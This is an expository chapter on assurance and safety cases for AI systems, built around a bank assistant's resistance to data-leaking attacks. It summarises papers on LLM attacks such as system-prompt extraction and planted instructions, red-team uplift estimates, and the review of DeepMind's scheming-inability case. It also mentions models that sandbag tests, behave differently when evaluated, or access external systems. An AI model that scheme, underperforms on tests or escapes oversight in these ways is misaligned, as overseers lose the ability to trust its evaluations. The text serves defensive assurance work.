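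The second stage turns a requirement on the car into requirements on the model. In Hawkins and colleagues' example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions. A model that draws boxes around people in images can't be tested directly against that requirement, so the engineers require each box to be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. They add a performance requirement, such as detecting people in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and robustness requirements, such as working across a stated range of lighting. AMLAS makes both performance and robustness requirements compulsory.

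The case must then support two claims: that the model meets these requirements, and that a model which meets them would make the car safe enough. Test results support the first claim. Support for the second comes from domain experts reviewing the requirements, or from engineers simulating a car whose model meets them exactly. The second claim is needed because a model could pass every test and still be dangerous if the 10% figure was wrong.

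AMLAS also uses documents to make test results more credible. Engineers must keep a log of how they kept the verification data from the developers, which an auditor can check without running the model. Without this log, the accuracy figure is much weaker evidence, because the developers may have tuned the model to the test. Records of data collection and training serve a similar purpose, and GSN allows engineers to attach them to a particular link in the argument as reasons to trust that link.

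Hawkins and colleagues also want engineers to translate verification results from pixel values into terms that matter to the system, such as steering angles. Engineers then have to keep checking their assumptions while the system is in use. If they assumed daylight, the car must monitor light levels and hand control back to the driver when it gets too dark.

The guidance is less suited to the bank. It focuses on models trained once on labelled examples, particularly classifiers, and defines robustness in terms of inputs that differ somewhat from the training data. It covers security requirements only if they affect safety. The bank can reuse the method for deriving requirements and protecting the test data, but it needs an assurance case built around someone who is trying to make the system fail.

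### Cases for language models under attack

In *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) propose assurance cases in which one argument covers measured robustness, compliance with checklists, and the qualitative reasoning between them. In a companion paper, *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs*, they list 23 duties in the EU's AI Act that bear on safety, security or robustness, many of them qualified by words such as "appropriate" or "suitable". Neither an attack success rate nor a completed checklist shows that a defence is appropriate, so the provider also has to give qualitative reasons why it is.

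They define an adversarial attack broadly, as any input that may lead to output the developers didn't intend, whether or not the user meant harm. They then sort safeguards into five layers, following a message through an application:

1. The interface can deter or limit people before they send anything, for example with access controls, limits on length, or warnings.
2. Input checks examine the message before it reaches the language model.
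3. The model itself may have learned in training to refuse harmful requests.
4. Output checks look for harmful content before the user sees it, and may involve a person.
5. Downstream measures reduce the harm from output that gets through. For example, a programmer can run generated code in an isolated environment first.

A sixth layer, reasoning and reporting, covers the other five. In this layer, developers track how well each safeguard works over time, investigate incidents and inform the authorities. Momcilovic and colleagues regard assurance cases as its fundamental part.

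Their first example is a model that translates and writes computer code. The top goal is that the system is robust to adversarial attacks, and the strategy is to place targeted safeguards around each coding task. The evidence includes tests that translated code still does what the original did, and a library of checks for known weaknesses such as SQL injection, where text typed by a user runs as a database command. A counterclaim, their name for an attack entered as a challenge, is that an adversary may switch context or find complicated edge cases that the safeguards don't cover. Because code either passes or fails a test, developers can measure how much of users' code their tests cover and use the gaps to generate new defeaters.

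The second example concerns ordinary language, where harm is harder to define and detect. The case divides attacks into those written by people and those generated by programs. Its safeguards include filters that look for suspicious characters, reject text to which the model assigns a very low probability, or reword a message before it reaches the model. One counterclaim is that certain sets of characters can still make the system reveal its hidden instructions. Another is that attackers may work backwards from the output they want to an input that produces it, and the paper predicts that this problem will remain.

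When a new attack appears, the developer adds it to the case as a defeater and reconsiders the safeguards and claims it affects. A developer who bought the model may be unable to retrain it, but can restrict what users may send until they find a better solution. Momcilovic and colleagues assume that some attacks will succeed, and judge a case by how well the system deals with them.

Another companion paper, *Towards Assurance of LLM Adversarial Robustness using Ontology-Driven Argumentation*, links measurements to the argument. A database holds the success rate of each known attack on each model, so an engineer can look up the figure behind a claim. One entry gives a rate of 0.5 for an attack on a Llama 2 model. An auditor who saw it under a claim of robustness could ask why the model is considered robust when the attack succeeds half the time.

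These cases are illustrations, and both companion papers leave evaluation to future work. Nobody has reported whether teams that use such cases find more weaknesses or have fewer incidents. The examples rest on a review of common attack patterns, so they are strongest against attacks that researchers already know. The top goal "robust to adversarial attacks" is also too vague for the bank.

### The full case for the bank's assistant

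The bank's earlier claim dealt only with the leak rate. An assurance case that covers the assistant in use also has to deal with attacks that don't exist yet, so the bank extends the claim:

*An outsider who can only send messages obtains another customer's data in at most 1 in 1,000 attempts. If a new attack raises that rate, the bank disables the lookup function within an hour of confirming a second leak in one day.*

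The context supplies details missing from the original claim. The bank names the release and assumes that attackers have read the assistant's instructions. It defines an attempt as one conversation of up to 20 messages. The claim does not cover bribed employees or planted instructions. A separate paper explains why the bank considers 1 in 1,000 good enough for its customers.

Suppose also that the bank has chosen the safer design, in which the lookup function takes the customer's identity from the login. The strategy is to show that the assistant met the limit in tests, that the result also holds for the version customers use and the people who attack it, and that the bank will react if the result stops holding.

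| Sub-claim | Evidence | A defeater | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The tested version is the one in service | Release records for the model, instructions and software; the supplier's contract | The supplier changed the model after the test | A contract that fixes the version, or a new test after each change |
| 2. Software outside the model limits access to accounts | Source code; permission records; direct requests for other accounts, all refused | The model can also search summaries of past conversations, which the login check doesn't cover | Extending the check to the summaries and requesting another customer's |
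| 3. The bank detects leaks and acts in time | Logs; staff rotas; the record of a drill held at night | The monitoring program finds only leaks that contain an account number | Planting other kinds of leak and counting how many it finds |
| 4. The success rate in tests supports the limit | 2,995 attempts on invented customers without a leak | Most of the attempts reworded a few ideas | More ideas, and an analysis that allows for the similarity |
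| 5. The tested attacks are at least as effective as those of real attackers | The threat model; the testers' success in finding a planted leak; logs of real attacks | Somebody has published a new attack since the test | Trying the attack on the current version and including it in a new test |

Auditors can supply the evidence for the first three sub-claims, including some small tests of whether controls work. Testers supply the evidence for the fourth. The fifth is an argument that draws on both sets of evidence.

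The first sub-claim has to cover the assistant's instructions as well as its model, because a small change in wording can alter behaviour a great deal. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) had AI agents play a game in which they must pool resources or lose a member. With one model, when the rules named the agent that would bear the loss, the others let that agent be eliminated in 81% of games, up from 22%, though the payoffs were identical. The rule that was safest for one model could be the least safe for another. The game is very different from banking, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a test of last month's instructions applies to this month's.

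The second sub-claim makes the fifth easier to defend. With the login check in place, the realism of the bank's attacks matters mainly for routes that the check doesn't cover, such as the conversation summaries. If the bank removes the summaries, or puts them behind the check as well, it has less to prove in the rest of the case.

For the remaining routes, the bank can try to show that its testers were stronger than most future attackers, since it can't draw a random sample of those attackers. The testers had read the assistant's instructions, were paid for each leak they found, and had a month. This is a reasonable argument that the assistant would withstand a curious customer, but a weaker one that it would withstand an organised gang, whose members may have more time and share methods the testers have never seen.

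A newly published attack can also overturn the fifth sub-claim without any change to the assistant. Suppose the bank tries such an attack and it succeeds 3 times in 200. If real attackers use it in one attempt out of 20, it causes 0.75 leaks per 1,000 attempts, three-quarters of what the bank allows. If its use spreads to half of all attempts, it causes 7.5 leaks per 1,000. The sub-claim is in doubt from the day the attack is published, and defeated once the bank sees how often it works and how widely people use it.

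### If one kind of evidence is missing

If the bank kept its tests but dropped the audit, it would have 2,995 clean attempts against an assistant on a test server. An engineer might have switched off the login check on the live system during an outage and forgotten to turn it back on. Another 10,000 attempts on the test server wouldn't reveal this, but an auditor who compared the two systems' settings could find it in a few minutes. The bank would also have no evidence that anybody is on duty at night to disable the lookup function, so the second half of its top claim would be unsupported.

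Now suppose it keeps the audit and drops the tests. The auditor can confirm that the live system matches the approved design, that the login check is in the code, and that staff completed the drill. If the login check covers every route to customer data, that is good evidence that leaks will be rare. But as long as the model can search the summaries, nobody knows how often a message will get it to reveal one, so the fourth sub-claim on a GSN diagram would have no supporting evidence.

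The bank could also collect both kinds of evidence but leave out the fifth sub-claim. The diagram would look almost complete, and a reader might not notice that nothing in it connects the tested attacks to the attacks the bank should expect.

### From red-team results to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a longer case for a hypothetical company whose AI assistant could help an amateur cause large-scale harm. The company argues that its safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold, measured for example in expected deaths or financial damage per year, because it can't argue that the model is incapable.

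Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a malicious user would need to ask. Red teamers then try to get the requests answered, and the company records how many each red teamer has succeeded with over time. The company would ban a real user's account, but it doesn't ban the red teamers because that would disrupt the experiment. Instead, a second team estimates how long a ban would have delayed them, and the company adds that delay to the recorded times.

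The result is a measure of effort, and the company still has to convert it into a risk. It uses the formula

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance that somebody who spends time t succeeds. Experts estimate these from surveys of their own judgement and tests of what the model can do. The safeguards affect p(t) because they delay every stage of an attempt by as long as the red team needed.

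Suppose, using invented figures, that ten amateurs a year make an attempt. With an unprotected assistant, someone who works for 100 days and gets 500 requests answered has a 10% chance of success, and 30% of the amateurs would persist that long. Ignoring those who give up sooner, this gives 0.3 expected successes a year. The red team's results suggest that getting 500 answers past the safeguards takes an extra 150 days, so a 10% chance of success now takes 250 days of work. If 5% of the amateurs would persist that long, the expected number falls to 0.05. If 0.02 successes a year would have happened without any assistant, the assistant adds 0.03. The company multiplies this by the expected damage per success and compares the result with the threshold.

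The company repeats the evaluation while the assistant is in use, and promises to correct any problem within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because an attempt takes a long time. A month's delay would therefore be acceptable.

The structure is much like the bank's. One sub-claim is that the safeguards tested are a conservative stand-in for those in use, and another is that the red teamers are more competent on average than the people they represent. The company supports the second by hiring people with a record of getting past safeguards, paying them well for success, and making sure they own no shares in the company. Another sub-claim, that the model behaves the same way in the evaluation as in deployment, is missing from the bank's table. The bank should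 probably add it, since a model that recognises a test may behave more cautiously during it.

The case relies heavily on expert judgement, which is the only evidence listed for the sub-claims that the set of requests is representative and that the uplift model (the calculation above) is cautious. The evidence that the company will correct problems within a month is its own policy promising to do so. An auditor would want the record of a drill, and Clymer and colleagues do recommend practising before release. They also call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that making every estimate cautious may raise false alarms. They still think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, which seems right so long as readers see the estimates behind the final number.

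The method works where causing harm takes weeks and many requests, because each request takes the attacker time and the developer has time to respond. The bank can't copy it directly, because one successful conversation is enough to expose a customer. Clymer and colleagues say that this kind of case is difficult to make when a few requests can do significant damage, and they leave open the problem of harms that happen too quickly for the developer to respond.

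### Cases that update themselves

Someone has to keep a case accurate as the system changes. In *OntoGSN*, Momcilovic and colleagues warn that this work discourages developers from writing cases at all, or results in poorly maintained cases that inspire false confidence. Their software lets an engineer search a case much like a database. The bank could use it to find evidence more than 180 days old, sub-claims with no evidence, or the parts of the case that a particular attack affects.

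*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes that the development pipeline, the programs that build, test and release a system, generate most of the assurance case. Each test produces a record that lists the property measured, the method, the result and the conditions, with a link to the logs. The record also contains a digital fingerprint of the exact file tested. If anyone changes the file, its fingerprint no longer matches the record, and the pipeline rechecks that component and everything that depends on it. It blocks the release if the results break a rule.

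This would automate much of the checking for the bank's first sub-claim. If a developer edited the assistant's instructions on Friday, the pipeline would not release them based on Thursday's test. It would help less with a model the bank rents, because the bank can't fingerprint a file that stays on the supplier's computers.

Zhao's system also has rules for combining results, so that developers don't have to repeat every test. In the worked example, a chatbot relies on 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 95%. Its developers add 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 80%, and the program calculates a combined accuracy of 92%. This is the correct average over documents, but users who mostly ask about the new material will get less accurate answers than that. An average would be even less suitable for measuring resistance to attacks, since an attacker needs only one document with a planted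 instruction.

Another suggested rule gives two models that vote together the lower of their robustness scores, so a pair with scores of 0.8 and 0.6 gets 0.6. Zhao calls this conservative, but the pair's true score could be lower because the models may withstand attacks on different inputs. In the worst case, both are right on only 40% of inputs and the vote is split on the rest. It is therefore safer to attack the combined system.

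Later in the example, after the chatbot's release, a monitoring program finds that its rate of factual errors has risen from 2% to 5%, probably because users have moved on to topics that its documents cover poorly. The program alerts the engineers because the rules require a rate below 3%, and it restores the previous version because the rate has also passed 4%. This quick automatic response is useful when an update has caused the problem, but here the older version would probably do no better. The example only demonstrates the workflow, and the proposal hasn't been tried across real products.

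Other researchers are working on parts of the same problem. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, describe a tool that rebuilds the argument whenever a formal specification or a proof result changes. *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (2026) argues for automatically identifying which claims each change affects, which evidence developers can reuse and which they must produce again. It also proposes that AI agents that write software should have only as much authority to release it as the current evidence justifies. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes letting evidence from use strengthen a claim as well as overturn it.

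Programs can maintain the links between files, results and claims, but some sub-claims depend on judgement. Zhao suggests that an expert should sign these, and that the pipeline should block the system's release without the signature. In the bank's case, the sub-claim about real attackers most clearly needs one. A program can report that someone has published a new attack and that the assistant withstood it 200 times, but it can't assess whether the person who ran those attempts was skilled. The bank needs someone who can judge that before signing.

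## How much confidence does an assurance case deserve?

Suppose the bank finds an expert to sign, and she is 95% sure of each of the five sub-claims in its case. The directors want to know how sure they can be of the top claim. Engineers disagree about whether a number can answer that question. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example for each side. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" in different ways, and a number might have prevented the confusion. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, managers relied on risk figures that were far too optimistic, although engineers had serious worries about the seals in cold weather.

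### Adding up the doubts

The simplest calculation adds up the doubts. The expert has a 5% doubt about each sub-claim, which makes 25% in all. If the top claim must be true whenever all five sub-claims are, her confidence in it should be at least 75%. For n premises with confidences c₁ to cₙ, the rule is

confidence in the conclusion ≥ 1 − [(1 − c₁) + … + (1 − cₙ)]

The 75% is the worst case, in which no two sub-claims fail together, so each adds its full 5% to the chance that something is wrong. If they fail independently, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If a single cause would make them all fail at once, that chance could be as high as 95%.

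These percentages are degrees of belief, unlike the 95% confidence that the bank gets from 2,995 clean attempts. The expert has to decide how strongly to believe the sub-claim given that result. She may also doubt that the top claim follows from the five sub-claims. If that doubt is another 5%, the guaranteed confidence falls to 70%.

Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended adding the doubts about an argument's premises or multiplying the confidences in them, but now advise against both for general use. Each extra premise lowers the calculated confidence, almost regardless of the argument. With 20 premises at 95% confidence, adding the doubts gives a guaranteed minimum of 0%, and multiplying the confidences gives 36%.

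Both calculations also treat every premise as necessary. The bank supports its sub-claim about account access with the source code and with direct requests for other accounts, all refused. Both support the same claim, so together they should raise the expert's confidence, but multiplying the confidence in each would lower it. Bloomfield and Rushby's new method therefore takes account of why a claim has several supports. It lets different checks on the same thing raise confidence, and it takes a weighted average of premises that each cover a separate part of the subject. It keeps the older product formula for certain steps.

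Even a rough figure can be useful, because the chance that an argument is wrong may matter more than the risk it describes. Bloomfield and Rushby give the formula

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₀

where P is the confidence that the argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is, and R₀ is the risk if it isn't. Suppose the directors are 95% confident in an argument for a leak rate of 1 in 1,000, and expect a rate of 1 in 50 if the argument is wrong. The overall risk is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 1 in 500. Slightly more than half of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong.

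### Bayesian networks and belief functions

A Bayesian network can represent causes that several claims share. The assessor draws an arrow from each cause to whatever depends on it, and supplies probabilities for each combination of causes. For example, the bank's fourth and fifth sub-claims both depend on its testers' skill. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the testers are skilled, and that each sub-claim is 99% likely to be true if they are and 50% likely if they aren't. Each sub-claim then has a probability of about 94%. Multiplying these gives 89% for both together, but the network gives 91%, because the two tend to fail together. If all five sub-claims depended on the testers' skill like this, multiplying would give 74% and the network 86%.

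A single probability can't distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence. An assessor might say 50% after seeing equally strong evidence on both sides, or because nobody has looked. Methods based on belief functions keep the two apart. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use a version called subjective logic, which divides each opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r observations in favour of a claim and s against, the usual settings give

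belief = r/(r + s + 2)

disbelief = s/(r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

If nobody has looked, uncertainty is 1. After 50 observations on each side, belief and disbelief are both 0.49 and uncertainty is only 0.02.

Herd and colleagues give every relation in an assurance case its own rule for combining such opinions. In their small example, the three pieces of evidence have beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the top claim has a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. Even with complete belief in all the evidence, belief in the top claim reaches only 0.86, because the steps of the argument add their own uncertainty.

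One goal in the example has no evidence. This doesn't lower the result, because the researchers treat the goal as a second source of support for a claim that already has one. An assessor who thought the claim needed both would get a much lower result. The rule for combining sources of support can therefore affect the result as much as the evidence does.

Herd and colleagues acknowledge that some of their rules assume independent evidence. Real cases often violate this assumption, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset or AI model. The bank's test results would not be independent either, because they all come from one assistant and one team of testers.

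### Techniques that gave implausible answers

In the NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017), Graydon and Holloway examined twelve ways to quantify confidence in an assurance argument. Five used Bayesian networks, six used belief functions or related methods, and one used weighted averages. They reproduced the proposers' own examples where they could, then altered them to see whether the answers still made sense. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could reproduce, and one had an example that didn't suit this kind of test.

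In one altered example, a system had 21 hazards, and the evidence that engineers had dealt with one of them was plainly inadequate. This lowered the score for the whole system only from 0.80 to 0.77, which was still acceptable under the technique. When Graydon and Holloway then described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 0.08.

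With another technique, they lowered the confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%. Confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%, even though someone who is almost sure the list is incomplete has little reason to think the system is safe.

A third technique scores a hazard record by asking whether a different person checked it, whether workshop attendance was recorded, and whether information on the staff's competence is available. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers with a long, well-documented history of incompetence who could earn top marks on every question. A poor checklist has the same fault, but this technique also expresses the result as a number.

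These examples don't show that the techniques do worse on average than an expert who uses none of them. Finding that out would take controlled experiments or historical studies, and Graydon and Holloway argue that those who propose a technique bear the burden of proof. They found little direct evidence for the techniques, just an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed after a presentation that one technique would lead to more accurate assessments. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different assessors reach similar figures, whether different but acceptable arguments for the same system get similar figures, and whether systems with higher figures have fewer accidents.

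They also doubted that anybody could apply the techniques to a full-sized case. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimated the work for a case with about 350 claims and pieces of evidence, a typical size for published cases.

| Method | Decisions, at worst | Decisions, on average | Hours, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
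| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Belief functions | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |

Certus is Diemert and Weber's own method, and it lets the assessor use words such as "high" and "certain" instead of numbers. The averages assume that software supplies sensible defaults for four out of five steps. The hours depend heavily on Diemert and Weber's acknowledged guess that each judgement about evidence takes five minutes. The belief-function method takes longest mainly because it requires two such judgements on each piece of evidence. If the guess is even roughly right, a company would have time for any of these methods, and the larger problem is whether the result means anything. An expert who spends five minutes on the bank's 2,995 attempts will probably not notice that most of them reworded a few ideas.

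### Resolving doubts before calculating

Bloomfield and Rushby call their approach to assurance cases Assurance 2.0. Assessors first check that every claim follows from the claims below it and any stated conditions. They also ask how much more likely each piece of evidence would be if its claim were true than if it were false, the same comparison that Kaur makes for clean test results. Next they search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. The developer must answer each one or show that the remaining risk is negligible. The assessors calculate confidence only after these steps.

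The second sub-claim in the bank's case is that software outside the model limits access to accounts. An assessor who discovers that the model can also search summaries of past conversations might lower her confidence in this sub-claim from 95% to 60% and continue calculating. Under Assurance 2.0, she would have to stop until the bank had extended the login check to the summaries or changed its claim.

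Numbers have a smaller role in this approach. According to *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a presentation on software for Assurance 2.0, assessors use them to keep track of the weak and strong parts of an argument, but not to decide whether to accept it. The software colours each part by how much doubt remains. Assessors can also use the figures to compare arguments or to see where further evidence would help most.

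Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this order of work protects their method from Graydon and Holloway's examples. Assessors would reject the system with the inadequately handled hazard before calculating anything, as they would if they had almost no confidence in the list of hazards. For less extreme doubts about the list, assessors using the new method multiply their confidence in the list by their confidence in the rest of the argument. If these are 85% and 90%, confidence in safety is 76.5%.

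Their answer is less convincing on the effect of dividing an argument more finely. Averaging premises held at 95% and 50% gives 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten parts, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign deserves less confidence than the whole. That is true, but the assessor has to lower the figures, because the formula does not. If the premises covered different routes to the bank's customer data, averaging would also hide the weakest one, much as Zhao's average over documents would.

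Assurance 2.0 aims for a conclusion that no credible new information would overturn. This standard is hard to meet for any claim about attackers, because new attacks are to be expected. The bank's top claim comes closer because it includes how the bank will respond to them. The approach also relies on people to recognise an unsound step, and Bloomfield and Rushby's reasoning doesn't show how reliably they will do so.

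### Outside reviewers and DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind claims that a model would need both the stealth of the most capable humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and cites tests as evidence that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities.

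*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) examines this argument using Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first read the case and noted their concerns separately, to avoid influencing one another. They then checked its scope and logic, worked out for themselves how the model could cause harm, weighed the evidence, and wrote three counter-cases arguing that the original was inadequate. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review began and could comment on a draft. Bloomfield was one of the reviewers, so the review was not an independent test of his method.

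Much of the reviewers' criticism concerns the claims in the case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that a safety case covers a system in a given context, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind's "system" was only the language model or also its tools and memory. "Internal deployment" could have meant deployment to a few research teams or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The case didn't define "severe harm" either, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from a single incident.

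The reviewers also challenged the premise that human employees under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind had used this premise to argue that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. The case labels its support for the premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing models with employees. They offered two counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

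CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own threshold. Both incidents show that one change can cause enormous harm if ordinary checks miss it, and DeepMind's argument needs a reason why a scheming model couldn't make such a change. But both were accidents, so they don't show how easily somebody could do the same damage on purpose.

The reviewers then rated how strongly the tests supported the claims:

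| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| It does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in actual use | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the particular kinds of situational awareness tested | Moderate |
| It lacks the basic situational awareness that would matter in actual use | Weak |

DeepMind had not ruled out that a model might deliberately do badly on a test. The tests also overlapped, so they provided less independent evidence than the same number of separate tests would have. DeepMind itself had listed several defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument), but did not explain why the remaining risks were acceptable.

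The reviewers used words rather than numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the evidence was not independent. The two who weighed the evidence found that doing so made them examine it from several angles, but that the output was not directly useful. Their experience slightly supports Bloomfield and Rushby's view that numbers should come second.

None of this shows that Gemini was dangerous. The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, but they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it only as research. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument more openly than most developers do, and this openness allowed them to find the faults.

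### When the case becomes paperwork

Britain adopted safety cases partly to stop people from following rules without thinking. Graydon and Holloway recount that a government committee in the 1970s found that lists of prescribed safety measures encouraged unthinking compliance and soon went out of date. A safety case would instead require operators to study their own risks and justify their precautions, but people can also produce one without thinking.

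In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod fleet between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger of hot pipes close to places where fuel could collect.

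Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as documentation of what they already believed. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported accepting the work without properly checking it. Anyone who checked only that the safety case was complete and had an independent adviser's approval would have missed these problems.

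AI developers may find it even easier to produce a convincing document that nobody understands. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) warns that developers work under growing time pressure and increasingly use AI to write such documents. An AI-written case may be coherent even if no person has thought it through. The paper proposes that whoever makes the safety decision should also have to show that they understand the case, for example by explaining it, predicting what would happen if part of it were wrong, and revising it in light of new evidence. It includes tests of these abilities, but nobody has taken them yet.

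### The case for keeping safety cases

Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod shows what happens when people write one badly and too late. Haddon-Cave himself did not recommend abandoning them. He wanted them to be shorter, clearer, kept up to date and written by people who know the system. Defenders propose independent review, a record of unresolved doubts, and starting the case early enough to influence the design.

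The DeepMind review is good evidence that independent reviewers can find important faults, even with little help from the developer. The Nimrod case shows that appointing a reviewer is not enough. Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, which usefully counters the developer's tendency to look for evidence that it is safe. They also note that, with closer contact with the developer, they could have sent the case back and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it.

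Some evidence suggests that engineers do record their doubts. The six published cases that Diemert and Weber used to set the size of their model contain an average of about 100 defeaters. One, for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider, lists 105 defeaters and nine remaining doubts. However, several of the six used a method built around recording doubts, so they may not be typical, and even a long list can omit the most important doubt.

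The argument for starting an assurance case early is persuasive but has less direct evidence behind it. The Nimrod had been in service for over 30 years before anyone wrote its safety case, so the case could not have influenced the original design. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried their method on an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and the work led them to change both the system and the decision. But they played all the roles themselves and had no product to deliver.

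### A safety case before training continues

In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards. The pause followed internal cyber tests in which an unreleased model accessed external systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before frontier training runs could continue.

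Requiring a safety case at this point has a clear advantage, because an AI system can cause harm before its release. But the requirement doesn't specify what claim the case must support. The claim could be that the model can't escape from its training environment, that staff would notice in time if it did, or that the finished model will be safe to release. These claims need very different evidence. OpenAI would also have to set the level of risk it will accept and decide whether a run must stop when someone raises a defeater that nobody can answer.

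A case for continuing a training run is harder to write than one for a finished product, because the tests can only cover the model as it was when training paused, and further training is meant to make it more capable. Barrett and colleagues raised a similar objection to DeepMind's case, since developers are working to give models some of the abilities that the case says they lack. They wanted the case to state which observations would make it invalid. For a training run, OpenAI would have to choose those observations in advance and check for them often enough to stop the run in time. The review of DeepMind's case took about four person-months, and a model in training might change before an equally thorough review was finished.

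## Who can check the evidence, and how long does it stay valid?

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could find faults in its reasoning by reading it, but they needed DeepMind to supply any missing facts. Other auditors and testers also depend on the company they are assessing, which affects what they can establish by controlling their access, and what the public learns by controlling what they publish.

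### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes auditors as black-box, grey-box or white-box, the same terms researchers use for attackers. A black-box auditor can only query the system, a grey-box auditor might also see the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and a white-box auditor can even fine-tune the model (train it further). The paper adds "outside-the-box" access to documents, source code, training data and the company's own test results.

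The table sets the tests that they list for each level beside some typical audit items.

| Access | Tests it permits | Audit items an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Fixed test sets, manual attacks, automated attacks that need no gradient, attacks developed on another model | Whether the system behaves as its documents claim |
| Grey-box | The same, plus attacks guided by the model's probabilities | Whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy |
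| White-box | The same, plus gradient-based attacks, changes to the model's internal signals, and fine-tuning | Whether the model in use is the exact file that testers attacked |
| Outside-the-box | None on its own, though it helps testers choose better ones | Data sources, development methods, permissions, responsibilities, earlier test results |

An assessor who wants to both audit and test a system needs more than one kind of access. Testing involves attacking the system, which can't be done with documents alone, while an audit may need facts that the model's parameters don't contain, such as who approved its release.

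Casper and colleagues object to black-box audits partly because the auditor can't study a system's components separately. An auditor who gets a refusal can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request, which matters if the company later changes the filter. Without the training data, the auditor also can't check whether it included the test questions. Nor can a black-box auditor fine-tune the model to look for harmful abilities it doesn't normally show.

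*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Querying a system gives concrete evidence about that system, works for any type of model, and carries less risk than stronger access. The results may not match how the system behaves in practice, although the paper says they are guaranteed to, because a model may detect a test or run with different settings in use. The two papers still largely agree, since black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

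Companies worry that white-box auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any computation on the model without being able to copy its parameters. They also want the auditors' access disclosed in every audit, because readers can't interpret a clean result without knowing it.

### What the bank can inspect

The bank rents its language model and can only query it. The bank has full access to everything it built around the model, so its testers can read the assistant's instructions and watch every request to the lookup function. On a test server, they can also switch off the login check and attack the model in isolation.

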